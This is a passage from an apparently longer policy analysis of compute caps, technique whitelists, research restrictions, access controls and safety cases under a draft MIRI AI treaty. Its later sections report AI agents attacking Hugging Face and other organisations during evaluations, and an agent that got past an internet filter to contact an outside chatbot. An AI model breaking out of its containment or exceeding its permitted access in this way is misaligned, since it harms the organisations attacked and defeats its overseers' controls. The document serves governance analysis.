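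The hybrid doesn't fully avoid the same dilemma. The modifier is the first to judge whether its own change is risky, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that the change isn't. Emergent misalignment is also hard to predict by reasoning about consequences, since the fine-tuning examples can look innocent. Hacker and Holweg want the original developer to test the base model under general conditions and the modifier to test the new version in its intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later run the same tests on both versions and identify which company introduced a fault.

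Their definition of an insubstantial change fits catastrophic risks poorly. They would allow a modification that makes a model worse in one respect if it improves several others that matter more for the model's intended purpose. A change that helps a medical model give more accurate diagnoses, but also better instructions for growing a pathogen, might count as insubstantial. Weighing risks against each other makes sense for errors and bias in a commercial product, but much less sense for a rule meant to prevent mass casualties.

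Adding the test to the EU's rule would be a clear improvement, because few modifications reach the rule's high compute threshold. Combining it with MIRI's cap would be harder. A modifier who misjudges the risk under the AI Act may have to file paperwork or face liability, but under a treaty that treats violations as attempts to build superintelligence, a company would need much more certainty than a consequence scan can give.

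### Approved techniques and restricted research

The MIRI draft includes a rule that depends on method as well as compute. Under Article IV, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the treaty's technical agency maintains. The agency can also approve a set of small changes in advance so that a developer can adjust a training run without stopping it.

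Suppose a university wants to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train an open-weight model with a new reinforcement-learning algorithm. The run is within the post-training limit, but inspectors would have to refuse it until the agency added the algorithm to the whitelist. The same algorithm would need no approval in a run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP, because the whitelist doesn't apply to runs of that size.

Article VIII restricts research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, adopts a similar plan and gives distributed training as an example of research to restrict. The whitelist helps to enforce these restrictions, because if a developer has an unknown technique, inspectors have evidence that somebody did restricted research.

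Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they argue that a cap would fail without it. AI improves through better methods as well as more compute, so a treaty that limits only compute would still let it improve. If methods kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

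They worry more about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. If a new fine-tuning method saved as much, a run at the limit of 10^23 FLOP would do what takes 7.2 × 10^23 today. AI might also be built without deep learning and with far less compute, in which case the chip controls would offer little protection.

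It is hard to say which research would be allowed. The draft defines methods for creating frontier models to include training algorithms, model architectures, data selection, data generation and the software that splits text into tokens. It leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions can have little effect outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it. A hospital researcher who finds a better way to clean training data for a medical model has probably also found something useful for general models. The draft allows exemptions for safe, specialised work, but the finding would be just as useful to others once it was published.

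Legal limits on censorship could also be an obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of US law, supports classifying dangerous AI research and requiring official approval. But US courts presume that orders against publication are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government has to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. MIRI's case rests largely on many small advances adding up over years, so it would be difficult to persuade a judge that one paper on training efficiency poses an immediate threat. Scher and colleagues note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, which shows that governments can limit some science.

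In the United States, the largest obstacle to approval rules is the law on how agencies make regulations, according to *Governing AI R&D*. That law would probably be especially burdensome for an agency that had to update the whitelist for each new training technique.

Enforcing a research ban is also difficult because a useful idea may fit in a few lines of code. The draft relies on there being few people with the necessary skills, which it estimates at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. That could work reasonably well for large teams at AI companies, where many people would know about a project, but it would do less to stop one researcher testing a fine-tuning method on a small cluster. It would also work less well if AI systems could do much of the research, which is one of MIRI's reasons for wanting a treaty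 before they can.

Despite these objections, a long-lasting cap must account for improving methods. If governments won't restrict research, they will have to keep lowering the FLOP limit or accept that it permits stronger models each year. Article XIII of the draft provides for tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so the agency could see whether the same compute was producing stronger models and lower the thresholds if so.

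### Who can change the parameters

All these rules are easier to enforce when few people hold a model's parameters. If the original developer keeps them private, customers can still modify the model through a fine-tuning service, where they upload examples and the developer trains a copy on its own chips for them to use. The developer can inspect the examples, record the exact compute used, test the modified model and withdraw it later. It could also keep the running total of each model's training compute that a cap requires.

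The main weakness is that the developer earns money from the customers it is supposed to police. Harmless-looking data can also have harmful effects, so inspecting the training examples isn't enough and the developer would have to test the modified model. A company with thousands of customers would want to automate most of that testing. A government could require the tests and audit a sample of them, which is far more practical than finding thousands of separate people and companies that modify models.

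A government can also act quickly when one company controls access. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because it feared people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide, Fortune (2026) reports. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but it mentioned no change for Fable 5 in its letter. The government couldn't have recalled the models this way if Anthropic had published their parameters.

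Restricting access can hinder people with good reasons to use a model. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, commercial AI services' safeguards against attackers blocked the company from analyzing more than 17,000 events from the attack. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran locally, without sending any credentials outside the company.

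For open-weight models, the remaining option is to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests rarely achieves this, because further training can undo it. Removing dangerous material from the data before pre-training seems to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological threats. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt.

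The attack in that test was small by the treaty's standards:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

MIRI's post-training limit would allow about 8,000 times as much, so the result doesn't show that filtering could withstand everything the cap permits, although an attacker might struggle to find that much relevant text. Filtering also works better at keeping out knowledge than skills. A developer can leave papers on pathogens out of the training data, but a model that learns to program will have learned much of what it needs for cyberattacks.

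Access controls can support a cap on training but can't make a dangerous model safe to publish. Controlling who holds the parameters is most useful before the developer publishes them. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning after their models attacked real organisations during safety tests. OpenAI had found that its agents probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

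Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the setting in which a model practises, such as a simulated computer network, so the pause depended on what the models were practising and where.

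OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The pause covered all other training, evaluation and inference in which the company's most capable models used tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

Compute played at most a small part in these decisions. OpenAI singled out its largest planned run, but it seems to have done so by comparing its runs with each other, not by applying a FLOP threshold. The other pauses depended on the purpose of the training, the environment, the model's capability and its access to tools. A small run with an internet connection could be more urgent to stop than a much larger one on maths problems, but a limit of 10^23 FLOP could stop the larger run and allow the smaller one.

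The companies could define their pauses loosely because they applied the pauses themselves. An outside inspector would need to know what "higher-risk" meant and examine each environment to see whether it qualified. A company under competitive pressure might also apply its own definition more narrowly.

OpenAI's September proposal would turn this kind of judgement into a rule by requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. For a reinforcement-learning run, it might explain what the model can reach from its environment, how staff would notice an escape and what would make them stop the run. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes using safety cases alongside compute caps to protect some developers from strict liability, which would otherwise make them pay for harm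 even if they hadn't been careless. To qualify, developers would have to show that a system was weak, narrow or well controlled.

Safety cases work only if a competent, independent reviewer can reject them. MIRI's draft could add them and keep its cap, because inspectors already have to approve the larger permitted runs. A safety case would give inspectors a reason to refuse a run that uses only approved techniques but lets a capable model practise hacking with a live internet connection.
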